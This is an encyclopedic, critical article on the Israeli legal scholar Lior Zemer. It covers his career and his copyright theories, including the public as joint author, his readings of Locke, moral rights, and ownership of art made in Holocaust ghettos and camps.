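# Lior Zemer: legal career and copyright scholarship

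## Who is Lior Zemer, and what posts has Zemer held?

Lior Zemer is an Israeli legal scholar who works mainly on copyright. He joined the Harry Radzyner Law School in Herzliya in 2006 and became its dean in 2021, around the time its parent institution, IDC Herzliya, became Reichman University. He is best known for arguing that the public helps to make every creative work and should therefore hold a share of the rights in it, a case he set out at length in his book *The Idea of Authorship in Copyright* (2007). More recently, he has written about the copyright in art that Jewish prisoners made in ghettos and camps during the Holocaust. He also writes about European Union law and the EU's relations with Israel.

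Copyright is the exclusive, time-limited right to copy, adapt, perform and publish an original work such as a novel, a song or a painting. In the United States, the European Union and Israel, it generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. In law, the author is the person who creates the work and is usually the first owner of the copyright, though an author can sell it and an employer often owns what its staff produce. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may write a play about lovers from two feuding families, but reprinting a living playwright's version requires consent. Ideas, facts and works whose copyright has run out make up the public domain, which nobody owns and everyone may use. Moral rights, which are separate from the right to earn money, let authors insist on being named and object when somebody distorts their work.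 In many countries, authors keep these rights even after selling the copyright. As Craig (2011) pointed out in *Authorship and conceptions of the self*, copyright regulates "the production and exchange of meaning and information", so it also affects readers, teachers and music fans.

Joint authorship is the most important concept for Zemer. Two or more people who make one work together share both the authorship and the ownership, but it is difficult to decide who counts as one of them. Under the American statute, this depends on whether the contributors intended to merge their parts into a single whole. The British statute doesn't mention intention, and the test is whether they collaborated and whether their contributions are distinct. American judges have read the intention test strictly. In *Thomson v. Larson* (1998), which Zemer (2006) cites on this point in *“We-Intention” and the Limits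 of Copyright*, an appeals court rejected the claim of Lynn Thomson, a script adviser who had helped to rework the musical *Rent*, because the playwright, Jonathan Larson, had never meant to share authorship with her. Simone (2014), in *Copyright and Collective Authorship*, an Oxford thesis on Wikipedia, Indigenous art, scientific teams and film, found that much of the case law and scholarship also takes a strict approach, to keep the number of authors down.

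Some proposals would loosen this. *The Author and the Other*, an article that grew out of a Bar-Ilan University dissertation and in which the author thanks Zemer for comments, would give minor contributors a proportionate share of the rights. Those whose contributions are too slight for copyright would get only a moral right to be credited. This reform would still cover only people who could be identified by name. As a doctoral student, Zemer was already making a much broader claim, that the whole public is a joint author of every song and novel.

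### Education and early work

Zemer began his career with a legal internship at Israel's Ministry of Justice, in the office of the deputy attorney general. According to the fullest account of his career, Reichman University's *פרופ' ליאור זמר*, he was also on the research team of the codification committee during that time, which was working on a single civil code for Israel. After his first degree, he earned an LL.M. (Master of Laws) from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, magna cum laude, and an M.St. (Master of Studies) from Oxford, with distinction. Reichman University (2021) also lists research awards from the Hebrew University, Oxford and York University in Toronto, and a prize from the Israel Parliamentary Association.

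Before the doctorate, Zemer also worked in Luxembourg at what were then the European Union's two main courts. Reichman University's *Prof. Lior Zemer* records that he was assistant lawyer to the Irish judge J.D. Cooke at the Court of First Instance, and to the Swedish judge Stig von Bahr at the higher court, the Court of Justice. The Court of First Instance, since renamed the General Court, heard many of the cases that companies and individuals brought against the Union's institutions. This experience probably influenced his early writing more than his interest in copyright did. The oldest articles on his publication list, from 2002 to 2004, are all about European law and trade, and the first on copyright dates from 2005.

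He earned his Ph.D. at Osgoode Hall Law School at York University. *Thesis Survey*, a list of Canadian law theses printed in the McGill Law Journal in 2005, lists his dissertation as "The Idea of Public Joint-Authorship in Copyright". The thesis, or at least its central phrase, therefore predates the book by two years. The book's title drops the words "public" and "joint".

Zemer then published rapidly, listing nine articles on copyright for 2006 and 2007, most of them in American law reviews, in addition to the book. In the acknowledgments of *The Copyright Moment*, Zemer (2006) first thanks the legal philosopher Leslie Green, then a group of copyright scholars that includes Wendy Gordon, Rosemary Coombe and Carys Craig. Several of them had already criticised the picture of the author as a solitary genius. Coombe had objected to private ownership of shared cultural symbols, and Craig, on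 Zemer's reading, had argued that works produced by collective labour should have collective owners. Zemer credits Martha Woodmansee and Peter Jaszi in the same article with starting the attack on the solitary author, to which he wanted to add a property right for the public.

### Academic posts

Zemer's first regular teaching posts were at the Leicester and Birmingham law schools in England. He moved to Herzliya from the law school at University College London. Reichman University does not give a date for each post, but author notes in two articles that went to press in 2006 list Zemer as a lecturer at Leicester and a visiting assistant professor at Boston University. Since he moved to Israel that year, the London post was probably short, unless the notes were already out of date when the journals printed them.

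Zemer joined the Radzyner school as a lecturer in 2006, and the publisher's note for his 2007 book lists him there. He later founded a master's programme in law, technology and business innovation, which he still headed when he became dean. He also served as deputy dean. He became dean at the start of the 2021-22 academic year, when five of the university's schools changed deans. He replaced Amnon Lehavi, a scholar of property law who had been dean since 2016 and has since become the university's provost. In August 2026 Reichman University still listed Zemer among its executives as dean of the law school. The list gives no end date for his term, which would end that autumn if it were as long as Lehavi's.

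The school he took over opened in 1994 as the first school of what was then the Interdisciplinary Center, and in 2018 Israel's Council for Higher Education authorised it to award its own doctorates in law. In *Dean's Welcome*, a letter to prospective students from the first days of the renamed university, Zemer describes eight undergraduate tracks, three of which pair law with a second degree in business administration, government or psychology. He also mentions more than twelve legal clinics where students learn through practical work. As expected of such a letter, it praises the school, so it is weak evidence of the school's quality and more useful for seeing what the new dean chose to emphasise. He emphasised practical training and contact with law schools abroad through visiting teachers, student exchanges and the Law Schools Global League, a network of more than thirty schools that Radzyner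 helped to found.

Zemer was a regular visiting professor at Osgoode Hall from 2002 to 2007. Part of that period must have overlapped with his doctoral work there, if his thesis was as recent as its place in the 2005 survey suggests. He also held an appointment at Boston University School of Law from 2003. It ended in 2014 according to Reichman University's Hebrew biography of him, but in 2016 according to the university's *Program Staff and Leadership*. The notes in the 2006 articles confirm only that he held the Boston post in its early years.

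Zemer's other visiting posts seem to have been smaller commitments. He was a guest lecturer and researcher at Ghent University in Belgium, the University of Düsseldorf in Germany and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland. None of these posts has published dates. Católica Law's *Lior Zemer* also lists him as "Professor" at that Lisbon law school. Its biography gives his post as the deanship in Herzliya and does not describe his role in Lisbon, so the title is not enough to show that he holds a second permanent chair.

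Zemer has also taken part in a few public projects outside the universities. He worked on the submission proposing the Incense Route, the ancient trade road across the Negev desert, as a UNESCO World Heritage Site. He also helped prepare a memorandum of understanding between Israel, Jordan and the World Bank on restoring the Dead Sea. Both projects were unrelated to copyright and required someone familiar with international negotiation, which is closer to the other half of his research.

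### Work on the European Union and Israel

Zemer wrote most of this second body of work with Sharon Pardo, a scholar of European studies at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. Reichman University lists a book and ten articles by the two of them, including one article with a third author. The subjects fall roughly into three periods.

Zemer's earliest pieces deal with a customs dispute between Israel and the European Union. Their trade agreement lets Israel export most industrial goods to the EU duty-free if the goods originate in Israel. European officials did not accept that goods from factories in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories met that condition, and Israel did not want to treat those factories separately. The disagreement over "rules of origin" thus became a dispute about borders. Zemer wrote about it in Hebrew for the *Israel Tax Review* in 2002, and again with Pardo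 in "The Qualified Zones in Transition", published in the *European Foreign Affairs Review* in 2003.

The second group dates from the years when the Union was building its Neighbourhood Policy, a programme of closer ties with nearby countries, including Israel, that were not about to become members. "Towards a New Euro-Mediterranean Neighborhood Space" (2005) covers the political side. "Justice & Foreign Affairs" (2006) deals with the Court of Justice and the partner states, and a chapter that Zemer wrote alone in 2004 concerns *locus standi*, the right to bring a case before a court. That right matters a great deal to a neighbour of the Union, which can tie its trade and regulation closely to European rules and still have no vote on them. Zemer had worked in two sets of judges' chambers in Luxembourg and was well placed to examine the subject. Zemer and Pardo wrote about the Court again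 in 2007, in a Hebrew article on judicial activism, and in 2011, in "Bilateralism and the Politics of European Judicial Desire" in the *Columbia Journal of European Law*.

After that, the list has nothing on Europe until 2020. The later work instead examines how European law operates inside countries that never joined the European Union. One example is "European Law as Foreign Law", which the list places in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law* in 2021. A Hebrew article with Pardo covers the influence of European law on Israel's public and private law. Zemer and N. Nadiv focused on one field in "The European Origin of Israeli Labour Law".

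Zemer's book with Pardo is titled *Eurolateralism: Institutions, Policies and Legal Challenges of EU Foreign Relations*. The university's list describes it as forthcoming from the University of Toronto Press in 2021. The list stops in 2021 and also marks several articles from that year as forthcoming, so it is poor evidence of whether the book came out.

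## What does Zemer mean by saying that the public is an author?

Zemer opens *The Idea of Authorship in Copyright* (2007) by calling every copyrighted work a joint enterprise of the individual author and the public, and gives a chapter to "the public as a joint author". "The public" here means everyone. In one article, Zemer lists artisans, peasants, politicians, shoemakers and the people we meet on our way to work. Most members of the public will never hear of most of the works they are said to co-author.

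### The case for a public share

Outside the book, the argument is clearest in *The Copyright Moment*, where Zemer starts from the premise that nobody creates from nothing. Following the copyright scholar Jessica Litman, he points out that composers recombine sounds they have heard and novelists take plots from their lives and from other plots. He argues that the public made these materials. Languages and styles of music and painting exist because large numbers of people use and change them. An author contributes money, talent and a personal interpretation of the world, while the public contributes the "social and cultural capital" that lets the author turn talent into a work. Zemer counts both contributions as labour. He concludes that both the author and the public deserve property rights in every work, because people should be rewarded for their labour.

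Zemer's argument requires the public to own in common the materials that authors use. If those materials belong to the public domain, nobody owns them, and a person who uses them owes no one a share of the result. Zemer objects that theories of "original appropriation", which explain how the first person to take an unowned thing can become its owner, treat whatever has no private owner as if it had no owner at all. He notes that international agreements already treat the Moon and the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, which no state may claim for itself. The comparison shows that common ownership is a coherent idea, but governments negotiated those agreements, and no agreement gives the public title to the sonnet form or the twelve-bar blues.

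Even if the public did own its culture, influencing a work would not make the public its author. A primary school teacher can make a novelist's career possible without writing a word of the novels. Zemer answers that our idea of an author is a product of history and could have been different. He draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's analysis of social construction. According to Hacking, people who call something socially constructed usually mean that everyone takes it for granted although it need not have been as it is. Often they also mean that it is bad and needs radical change. Zemer thinks this describes both "the author" and "the original work". I don't think his argument establishes that the public is a joint author. Hacking also observed, in a passage Zemer quotes, that a thing can be avoidable without being bad. And if our present idea of authorship is bad, we could replace it in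 many ways that don't make the public a co-author.

Zemer's articles of 2006 do not specify what percentage of a copyright the public would own as an author. The publisher's summary of his book says that copyright works "should not be privately owned", but in *The Copyright Moment* Zemer says that he does not reject authors' rights or want to withhold their rewards. A literal share would be hard to administer. American co-owners can each use a work and license it non-exclusively without asking the others, as long as they share the profits. If every member of the public were a co-owner on those terms, anybody could reprint any novel. British co-owners need each other's consent, so nobody could license anything. Zemer does not explain in these articles who would act for the public. The closest he comes to a model is Steven Wilf's argument that the public helps to create the meaning of trademarks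 and should have a power to regulate them. On that reading, the public's share would be a power to restrict owners rather than a right to royalties.

But the law already restricts owners. Copyright expires, ideas stay free, and fair use permits some copying without consent. Zemer replies that fair use is narrow and treats the public as secondary, and that judges have no reliable way to separate free ideas from protected expression. He also argues that the public has earned a right, while these rules recognise only an interest. Only this last argument depends on the public being an author, because lawmakers could widen fair use or clarify the line between ideas and expression without accepting that claim.

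Reichman University lists five reviews of the book. Charlotte Waelde, reviewing it in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice* (2008), called it an excellent addition to a growing critical literature on authorship and praised the writing. She thought its main aim was to persuade readers that the individual and the public are joint authors. Roberta Rosenthal Kwall reviewed it in 2009 for an Indian institute of financial analysts. In her own book, *The Soul of Creativity* (2010), she calls for an American law of moral rights. Like Zemer, she thinks American law reflects too narrow a view of creativity, but moral rights would give individual authors more control over their works, whereas Zemer wants them to have less.

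### How Zemer reads Locke

The idea that labour creates property comes from the English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704). He argued that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own labour. Whoever picks an apple from a wild tree mixes their labour with it and so owns it. But people may not take more than they can use before it spoils, and they must leave "enough, and as good" for others. This argument suits defenders of copyright, because writers work hard and ideas don't run out. Adam Moore compared the author to someone drinking from a river. He later defended individual rights in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property* (2012), which lists Zemer among the scholars who read Locke differently.

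Zemer (2006), in *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean*, complains that both the defenders and most of their critics rely on a single chapter of 26 sections, "Of Property" in the *Second Treatise of Government*. Locke also discussed authors' rights in papers known as *Liberty of the Press*, though both groups assume he never wrote on the subject. The papers opposed the renewal of the Licensing Act of 1662, under which censors had to approve every publication and a London guild, the Stationers' Company, held perpetual rights in the books it registered. Locke complained that the guild made good editions of the classics too expensive for scholars. He proposed that people who buy copies from living authors should keep their property for a limited time, perhaps 50 or 70 years from the author's death or the first printing.

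Zemer is right that this disproves the claim that Locke had nothing to say on the subject. It also shows that Locke cared about readers, but not that he thought of them as co-owners, since the author or bookseller would hold the whole right until it expired. The papers give weaker support to Zemer's argument about duration than he suggests. He recommends Locke's figures as more reasonable than today's, but one of them, seventy years after the author's death, is the current American term.

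It is also doubtful that Locke saw copyright as a natural right at all. Technology Liberation Front's *Locke on Copyright* (2007) argues that labour gives an author title only to the physical copy, and that Locke regarded copyright as a policy tool for the public good. Locke's proposed clause would "vest a privilege" in the author, which sounds more like a grant than a natural right. Zemer replies that Locke counted intellectual work as labour, and cites a 1693 note in which Locke suggested that scholars spend nine hours a day on thought and reading and three on "some honest labour". But that wording sets study apart from labour. Zemer's better evidence is a sentence in "Of Property" about "Invention and Arts", which he takes to include intellectual work. However, the same sentence says that the results belong entirely to the maker, which leaves the public no share. Zemer calls this a mistake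 and says Locke made up for it a few years later in *Liberty of the Press*.

His use of Locke's two conditions is more persuasive. If someone picks every strawberry in a wild field, more will grow next season. If they uproot the plants, they have not left "enough and as good" for others, as Locke requires. Zemer compares exclusive rights that can last over a century to uprooting, because they stop people from making new works out of old ones. He thinks free access to the underlying ideas does not solve this. As the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued about Mickey Mouse, some creations become part of people's lives whether they like it or not. The comparison to uprooting is a little unfair, though, because copyright does end.

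Other scholars had already used these conditions to limit copyright. In 1993, Wendy Gordon examined conflicts between creators' claims and the public's fundamental entitlements, and concluded that existing law gives authors more than Locke's theory would justify. *Limiting Locke* (Damstedt, 2003) used the rule against waste to support fair use. Neither argument depends on the public being an author, and it is hard to see what practical limit Zemer's version adds.

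Zemer concedes that Locke's theory of property takes no account of collective labour, so he turns to the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which Locke denied that people are born with any ideas. The mind starts as "white Paper" and gets all its materials from experience. It receives simple ideas, such as yellow, cold or hard, and combines them into complex ones, such as a tune that a musician composes silently. Zemer infers that authors are social products and that their works are collective ones. Here he goes furthest beyond Locke, whose simple ideas come from objects and from observing one's own mind. A person can feel cold alone. Language and conversation support Zemer's inference better, because they are social, as Locke says. But the individual mind makes new complex ideas, and Zemer accepts that this justifies the author's own right.

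### Could the public pass the legal tests?

Joint authorship depends first on contribution. *Nimmer on Copyright* requires only a more than trivial addition, meaning more than a word or a line. Paul Goldstein, the author of a rival treatise, thinks each contribution must be copyrightable by itself, and American courts have largely agreed. In a footnote to the Locke article, Zemer says that the public "clearly qualifies" even under Goldstein's rule, since no work would exist without it. This confuses being necessary with being copyrightable, because every novel needs words, ideas and styles, and copyright protects none of them.

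Zemer's example of Picasso and Matisse shows how far the public is from meeting the tests for joint authorship. *The Copyright Moment* opens with the curators of a joint exhibition, who persuaded collectors to lend paintings by laying out cards with paired reproductions, such as Picasso's *Nude with Raised Arms* and Matisse's *Blue Nude*. Zemer calls the painters' long exchange a three-party project between Picasso, Matisse and the public. Suppose that Picasso painted his nude in answer to Matisse's. He might have taken a pose or a way of simplifying the body, but these are ideas, so Matisse's contribution fails Goldstein's test. The two did not work on the canvas together, so they did not collaborate as British law requires. The American intention test also fails unless both meant to merge their contributions into one picture. Matisse is therefore not a joint author of the painting, even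 though he was a named rival who influenced it directly. The public, which supplied a much older tradition of painting nudes, has a weaker claim.

Intention is the hardest requirement for the public to meet, and Zemer devotes an article to it, *"We-Intention" and the Limits of Copyright*. Zemer accepts Lawrence Becker and David Nimmer's view that nobody can be an author without intending to be one. Nimmer was thinking of Elisha Qimron, who obtained copyright in Israel for his reconstruction of a Dead Sea Scroll. A scholar who tries to recover an ancient text intends to produce a work, but arguably not a work of authorship. Zemer therefore has to show that the public can intend to author something.

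Zemer begins with an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it rains, people in the street run for the same shelter, each for their own reasons, whereas actors who make the same run for a film director are doing it together. But Searle thinks this shared "we intend" exists only in individual heads, and Michael Bratman explains shared intention as a web of individual attitudes, so neither account gives Zemer a public that can have intentions of its own. He prefers Margaret Gilbert, who argues that people form a "plural subject" when they openly express their readiness to commit themselves jointly. Gilbert allows that the members of such a group may never have met, as with "people living on this island". Zemer extends this to everyone, and takes the fact that people keep up languages, make treaties and try to protect the environment as evidence of a joint commitment to preserve their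 culture and take part in making it.

Gilbert requires people to express their readiness and to know that others have done the same, but Zemer accepts a tacit agreement and dismisses dissenters as marginal. He also says he relies largely on Deborah Tollefsen, but she finds the rationality of a group in the structure of an organisation, and the public has no such structure. The bigger problem is that wanting to preserve a culture is different from intending to make a particular work, since a person can care deeply about the future of music and have no intentions about next week's hit single.

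A general intention to author would also fail to satisfy the American statute. Zemer distinguishes it from the intention to co-author in a footnote. As the *Rent* case showed, even if the public had a will of its own, the novelist would also have to want to share authorship. Zemer returned to the rule in "Is Intention to Co-author an Uncertain Realm of Policy?" (2007), which Reichman University lists among his articles. His argument works better as a proposal to change the law of joint authorship than as an application of it.

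### Authorship as dialogue

A decade later, *Dialogical Transactions* (Zemer, 2017) described the same relationship in gentler terms, presenting creative works as the product of dialogue among artists and between artists and the public. Some of its evidence comes from museums. The National Museum of African Art in Washington introduced Sandile Zulu, from South Africa, to Henrique Oliveira, from Brazil. They exchanged ideas and techniques for a year and produced eight works. Oliveira shared the woods he was known for, and Zulu inspired him to work with fire for the first time. An exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York traced the invention of abstract art to a network of painters, musicians, poets and others who influenced one another, rather than to a single inventor.

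Zemer prefers the New York exhibition's account because dialogue "does not require an invitation". This gives the public a more active role than in his 2006 work, since it now responds to artists as well as supplying them with materials. But an invitation, or some other agreement to work together, also helps a court distinguish a collaborator from an influence. Zulu and Oliveira agreed to exchange ideas and techniques, while most readers and museum visitors have no such agreement with the artists they admire.

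The claim to ownership is also less prominent. Zemer now criticises social as well as economic theories of copyright, and describes the problem as how to give the public broad access while preserving authors' rights "commensurate with their efforts". In a footnote summarising *The Copyright Moment*, he says that an author combines jointly owned materials with a unique creative input, but he leaves out its main conclusion, that the public deserves a property right in the finished work. A footnote is weak evidence of a change of mind, but the opening of the later article has the same emphasis.

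*Multivoiced Authors*, published the same year, places the dialogue within the author's mind. Zemer borrows Dialogical Self Theory from psychology, which treats a person's self as many voices in conversation with one another. He argues that earlier accounts of authorship described outside influences but missed what happens within the author. The theory offers an explanation of how a shared culture gets into an individual's work, which the 2006 articles mostly took for granted. Zemer also considers what the theory could mean for ownership. It may weaken his earlier position, because if the public's voices are already part of the author, it is harder to treat the public as a second party with a separate share.

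## What rights does Zemer think authors and users should have?

### Fair use in Israel

In *Copyright Departures* (2011), five years after complaining that fair use was too narrow, Zemer argued that it should become the norm in copyright systems. Zemer also argued that copyright will survive only if its boundaries can keep moving. Gideon Parchomovsky and Philip Weiser had just suggested that copyright's golden era, if there ever was one, had ended about a decade earlier.

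Zemer used Israel as his case study. The Ottoman Empire brought a copyright statute to the region in 1910, with registration, deposit and a term of thirty years after the author's death. In 1924 Britain extended its Copyright Act of 1911 to Palestine, which it governed under a mandate. That Act had replaced twenty-two earlier statutes and became the model for copyright across the British Empire. Australia, Canada, India and others later wrote their own laws, but Israel kept the imperial statute until its parliament passed a new Act in 2007, which took effect in May 2008. By Zemer's account, Israel was the last of Britain's former dominions to write its own law.

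The old Act allowed "fair dealing" only for purposes on a closed list, such as private study, criticism or a newspaper summary. Using a photograph in a collage did not clearly fit any of them, however little harm it did. The 2007 Act follows the American model. It lists purposes only as examples, and judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market. They can therefore allow a use that nobody foresaw in 2007, but some users will learn only in court whether they broke the law. Israel also adopted the American test without the habits of the American courts that apply it. Zemer himself warns that judges and cultural attitudes, as well as statutes, move the line between private property and the public domain.

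Some users need a more definite rule than fair use. In 2015, Zemer and Aviv Gaon wrote about the Marrakesh Treaty, which countries adopted in 2013 to help people who are blind or cannot read ordinary print. Its members must let certain organisations make braille, large-print and audio copies without the copyright owner's consent, and send them to other member countries. Fair use might excuse the copying at home, but a library that wants to send the file abroad also has to consider the law in the receiving country.

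### Moral rights as a duty to the public

"Moral Rights: Limited Edition", Zemer's other main article of 2011, argues for strengthening authors' control over their works, which fair use limits. Published in the *Boston University Law Review*, it deals with authors' rights to be named and to object to distortion of their works. The usual case for these rights is that a work expresses its author's personality. Zemer adds that readers and viewers also have an interest in knowing who made a work and what its maker meant. He therefore treats moral rights as obligations to the public, and thinks they should be perpetual because people can still be misled about a work centuries after its author's death.

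This partly agrees with Zemer's earlier claim that the public shares in authorship, since both ideas give the public a right of its own. He lists "authorial collectivity" among the values that perpetual moral rights would serve. But the two ideas conflict when someone wants to change a work. If the public helped write a novel, it is hard to see why one co-author's intentions should bind all the others for ever.

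Zemer's argument from public information is a good reason for a permanent right to be named, because a credit informs readers and leaves them free to write their own versions. It is a weak reason for a permanent right to object to distortion, which can stop those versions from appearing at all, since a note in the new edition could tell readers what the author originally wrote.

### Art made in ghettos and camps

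Zemer applied this argument to its hardest case with Anat Lior, then a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School. In *Art and Copyright in Ghettos and Concentration Camps* (*Georgetown Law Journal*, 2021), they asked who should own the drawings, songs, plays, diaries and letters that Jewish prisoners made during the Holocaust. Both are grandchildren of survivors, and they call the article a manifesto.

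Most legal writing about art and the Holocaust concerns looted art that victims had owned but usually hadn't created, such as the Klimt portrait that Maria Altmann recovered from Austria. Zemer and Lior are interested in works that victims created themselves. Gela Seksztajn left more than 300 portraits, mostly of children, in a hidden archive in the Warsaw ghetto. Henryk Ross, the official photographer of the Lodz ghetto, buried 6,000 negatives, and about half were ruined by the time he dug them up after the war.

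Both this article and its sequel use the case of Dina Gottliebova Babbitt as their worked example. *Inhuman Copyright Scene* (Zemer and Lior, 2022), in the *Utah Law Review*, opens with her story. In Auschwitz, the camp doctor Josef Mengele forced Babbitt to paint watercolour portraits of Roma prisoners, which saved her life and her mother's. Seven of the eleven portraits were later found, and the Auschwitz-Birkenau museum displays them. Babbitt, who died in 2009, asked for their return, saying "my soul is in them". In 2001 the US House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting her claim. The museum refused. It considers the portraits its property and describes them as rare evidence of the genocide and part of the world's cultural heritage.

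One person can own the sheet of paper a portrait is on while another owns the copyright, which normally stays with the artist when the sheet changes hands. Babbitt wanted the sheets. If she also held the copyright, it should last until the end of 2079 under the usual term of life plus seventy years. Her heirs could then license prints or object to copies, but they could not use copyright to make the museum hand over the originals.

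Zemer and Lior often confuse the two kinds of ownership. In the Utah article, they write that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, works by Jewish prisoners belong to the countries of residence, such as Poland, and that the museum's claim to the portraits rests on this. This misreads the convention, which protects authors and their successors. A country does not become the owner of a work because its law applies. The two articles also cite different provisions of the convention for this rule. The museum's title to the paper must depend on how it acquired the paper.

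The Auschwitz museum has more than 2,000 works of art from the camps. The museum claims on its website that all material is its property unless marked otherwise. It allows free use for non-commercial education and forbids any use that harms the victims' good name. Other institutions have withheld works because somebody else might own the rights. The German National Library refused to supply images to the National Library of Israel because of "pending legal issues". A lawyer for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum told Congress in 2008 that the museum would not release certain works by unknown artists because doing so might infringe copyright. Stronger rights would make these two institutions even more cautious unless somebody had the authority to give them permission.

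Zemer and Lior say that academic legal research had omitted the question of copyright ownership in these works, and that scholars had "never debated" it. But Guy Pessach and Michal Shur-Ofry had published "Copyright and the Holocaust" in the *Yale Journal of Law & the Humanities* in 2018. They described victims' works as deliberate acts of remembrance, and argued that copyright still affects the collective memory of the Holocaust by limiting access to such material. The Georgetown article cites them several times, so Zemer and Lior knew of this work. Zemer and Lior can fairly claim to have focused on a new question, since they propose a new owner, while the passages they quote from Pessach and Shur-Ofry concern memory and access. Their claim in the Utah article to offer the "first inquiry" into the subject is harder to excuse, because they had published their own inquiry a year earlier.

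### Why the existing rules fall short

Zemer and Lior first consider fair use, the obvious way to make the works available. They think a documentary or exhibition would easily satisfy two of the four American factors, the purpose of the use and the nature of the work. Their main worry is that courts favour users who add something new, whereas Zemer and Lior want people to see these works as the prisoners left them. The worry is reasonable, but they attach it to the factor about how much a user takes, when it belongs to the one about purpose. They also worry about the effect on the market, because collectors buy such material. In January 2021, an auction house in Jerusalem offered a picture of the Compiègne camp that Abraham Berline had made on eggshells because he lacked paper. The bidding price was $8,000.

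They also discuss Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination as an example of copyright locking up the only record of an event. Josiah Thompson could not get permission to print frames from it in a book, so an artist copied them in charcoal. The owner sued and lost because the court found fair use, so the example supports that doctrine more than it undermines it. It still shows the doctrine's limits, because Thompson had already seen the frames, and fair use gives nobody a right to enter an archive and look. Babbitt could not have used fair use to recover a portrait either.

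The law on orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find, fits the problem better. Most works from the ghettos and camps are orphan works, because the Nazis often murdered the artist and every possible heir. European Union law lets museums, libraries and archives make certain uses of an orphan work after a diligent search for its owner, and orphan status in one member state applies in all of them. A rule Israel adopted in 2019 requires users to search for the owner, say that they are relying on the exception, and stop if the owner appears and objects. The United States has no such law, which explains the Holocaust museum's caution.

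Zemer and Lior object that a search for the owner will usually fail. This is less of an obstacle than they suggest, because orphan-works laws require a diligent search that finds nobody. They are right that searches could be simpler where the records have burned. Their deeper objection is that the law treats the works as ownerless although they share a Jewish heritage. An orphan-works law can let a museum show a drawing without deciding who should speak for the artist.

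The third difficulty is how long the rights last. Zemer and Lior argue that artists who worked while facing death had an exceptional bond with their works, and that their moral rights should therefore never expire. They also want the economic rights to continue, and write that the term of those rights begins only when a work leaves the archive, but copyright normally runs from the author's death. Bedřich Fritta, who hid some 200 pictures behind brick walls in the Theresienstadt ghetto, died in Auschwitz in 1944, so under the usual term his copyright ended in 2014. Special rules for posthumous publication protect some other works for longer. But an archive that refuses to show a work whose copyright has expired is relying on its possession of the object, so a change in copyright law would not by itself make the archive show it.

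Britain set a precedent for perpetual rights when it gave Great Ormond Street Hospital a permanent right to royalties from *Peter Pan*, without creative control over the story. Zemer and Lior would like legislators to do something comparable for Holocaust art, but they think this is unlikely because the law generally resists property rights that never end.

### Ownership by a community

They therefore turn to "traditional knowledge", the World Intellectual Property Organization's (WIPO) category for knowledge that a community develops and passes down through generations, including songs, stories and farming methods. WIPO says such knowledge need not be old, as long as it has a traditional link with the community. Zemer and Lior argue that the Holocaust has become part of Jewish identity through family memory, schools and an annual day of remembrance, and that the prisoners' works are part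 of what each generation hands on.

Zemer and Lior borrow the details from articles that WIPO drafted in 2014. Users would have to name the source, respect the community's culture and share any benefits. They suggest spending the money on the welfare of Holocaust survivors. The draft names indigenous peoples and local communities as the main beneficiaries, and it is doubtful whether a people living in dozens of countries fits that description. The text was also only a draft, so states would still have to adopt the rule.

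Zemer and Lior justify their claim with an idea from Zemer's early work, Margaret Gilbert's account of a group with a joint commitment. They no longer rely on Locke, whose theory they now find an insufficient basis for the claim. They add the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela's explanation of how individuals pool their wills into one. The idea of joint commitment is more plausible here than when Zemer applied it to the whole public, because Jewish communities have institutions and shared practices through which they can express a commitment to remember. It still doesn't show that the community intended to author any particular drawing, so at most it supports a claim to look after the works.

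Someone would also have to exercise the rights. Zemer and Lior do not settle who, but their examples include some candidates. Germany recognised the Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for victims, as heir to unclaimed property of Jewish communities. In 2020, Israel's attorney general asked a court to place a ledger from Bergen-Belsen with Yad Vashem, the national Holocaust memorial, as trustee. Either body could give permission to museum staff who are nervous about using material, which would be an improvement.

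Babbitt's case shows how community ownership could deprive an artist of her work. Zemer and Lior call the portraits her exclusive property, but conclude that Holocaust art should be owned by the whole Jewish community "and not by individuals". If Babbitt had wanted the portraits at home and the community's trustee had wanted them on public display, she would have won under the first principle but lost to a different institution under the second. The proposal also pays little attention to the people in the pictures. Mengele's sitters were Roma, and the Nazis murdered Roma in Auschwitz too. If a link with a persecuted community can justify ownership, the Roma community has a claim to these portraits that Jewish ownership would ignore.

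The Utah article puts more weight on the individual. Zemer and Lior now describe the works as "unquestionably their respective creators' exclusive property". They balance this with a public interest defence from British law and with compulsory licences, which let people use a work on set terms even if the owner refuses. That suits Babbitt better, because she would have kept her rights and schools and museums could still have reproduced the portraits.

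### Would perpetual rights restrict memory?

The main danger of these proposals is that permanent rights would make the Holocaust harder to teach. Teachers, publishers and filmmakers would need permission to use material that is now free or soon will be. In a 2018 survey that Zemer and Lior cite, 22 per cent of American millennials had not heard of the Holocaust or were not sure whether they had. Zemer and Lior think the copyright in Anne Frank's diary, which they say ended in 2015, should have lasted longer because of the circumstances in which she wrote it. A longer term would have let the foundation that owned the rights keep control of one of the most widely read accounts of the Holocaust.

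They reply that they want more access and insist that nobody should seal the works off from the public. In their view, private ownership keeps the works hidden, and perpetual authors' rights would make perpetual public use possible. They cite Pessach and Shur-Ofry's finding that copyright has limited access to such material, but that finding is at least as strong a reason to oppose longer copyright as it is to favour a different owner. They also don't explain how the law would secure the access they want. An owner who can refuse permission can keep a work from the public for any reason. Compulsory licences would largely solve this, so the Utah article has the better answer.

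They would not solve disputes about alteration. Zemer and Lior say that Holocaust works should remain "unaltered and unchangeable", but they allow exceptions. The artist Michal Rovner copied drawings by murdered children line by line onto the walls of a barrack at Auschwitz, and added colour to some. Zemer and Lior think the colour changed the children's message, but they accept the exhibition because it reaches young visitors, and suggest showing both versions. They also accept *Eva.Stories*, an Instagram retelling of a murdered girl's diary with hashtags and emojis, which had more than 1.1 million followers. Their working rule is that an alteration must not smear or defame the dead. The Auschwitz museum already imposes nearly the same condition, so the practical change would be who applies it.

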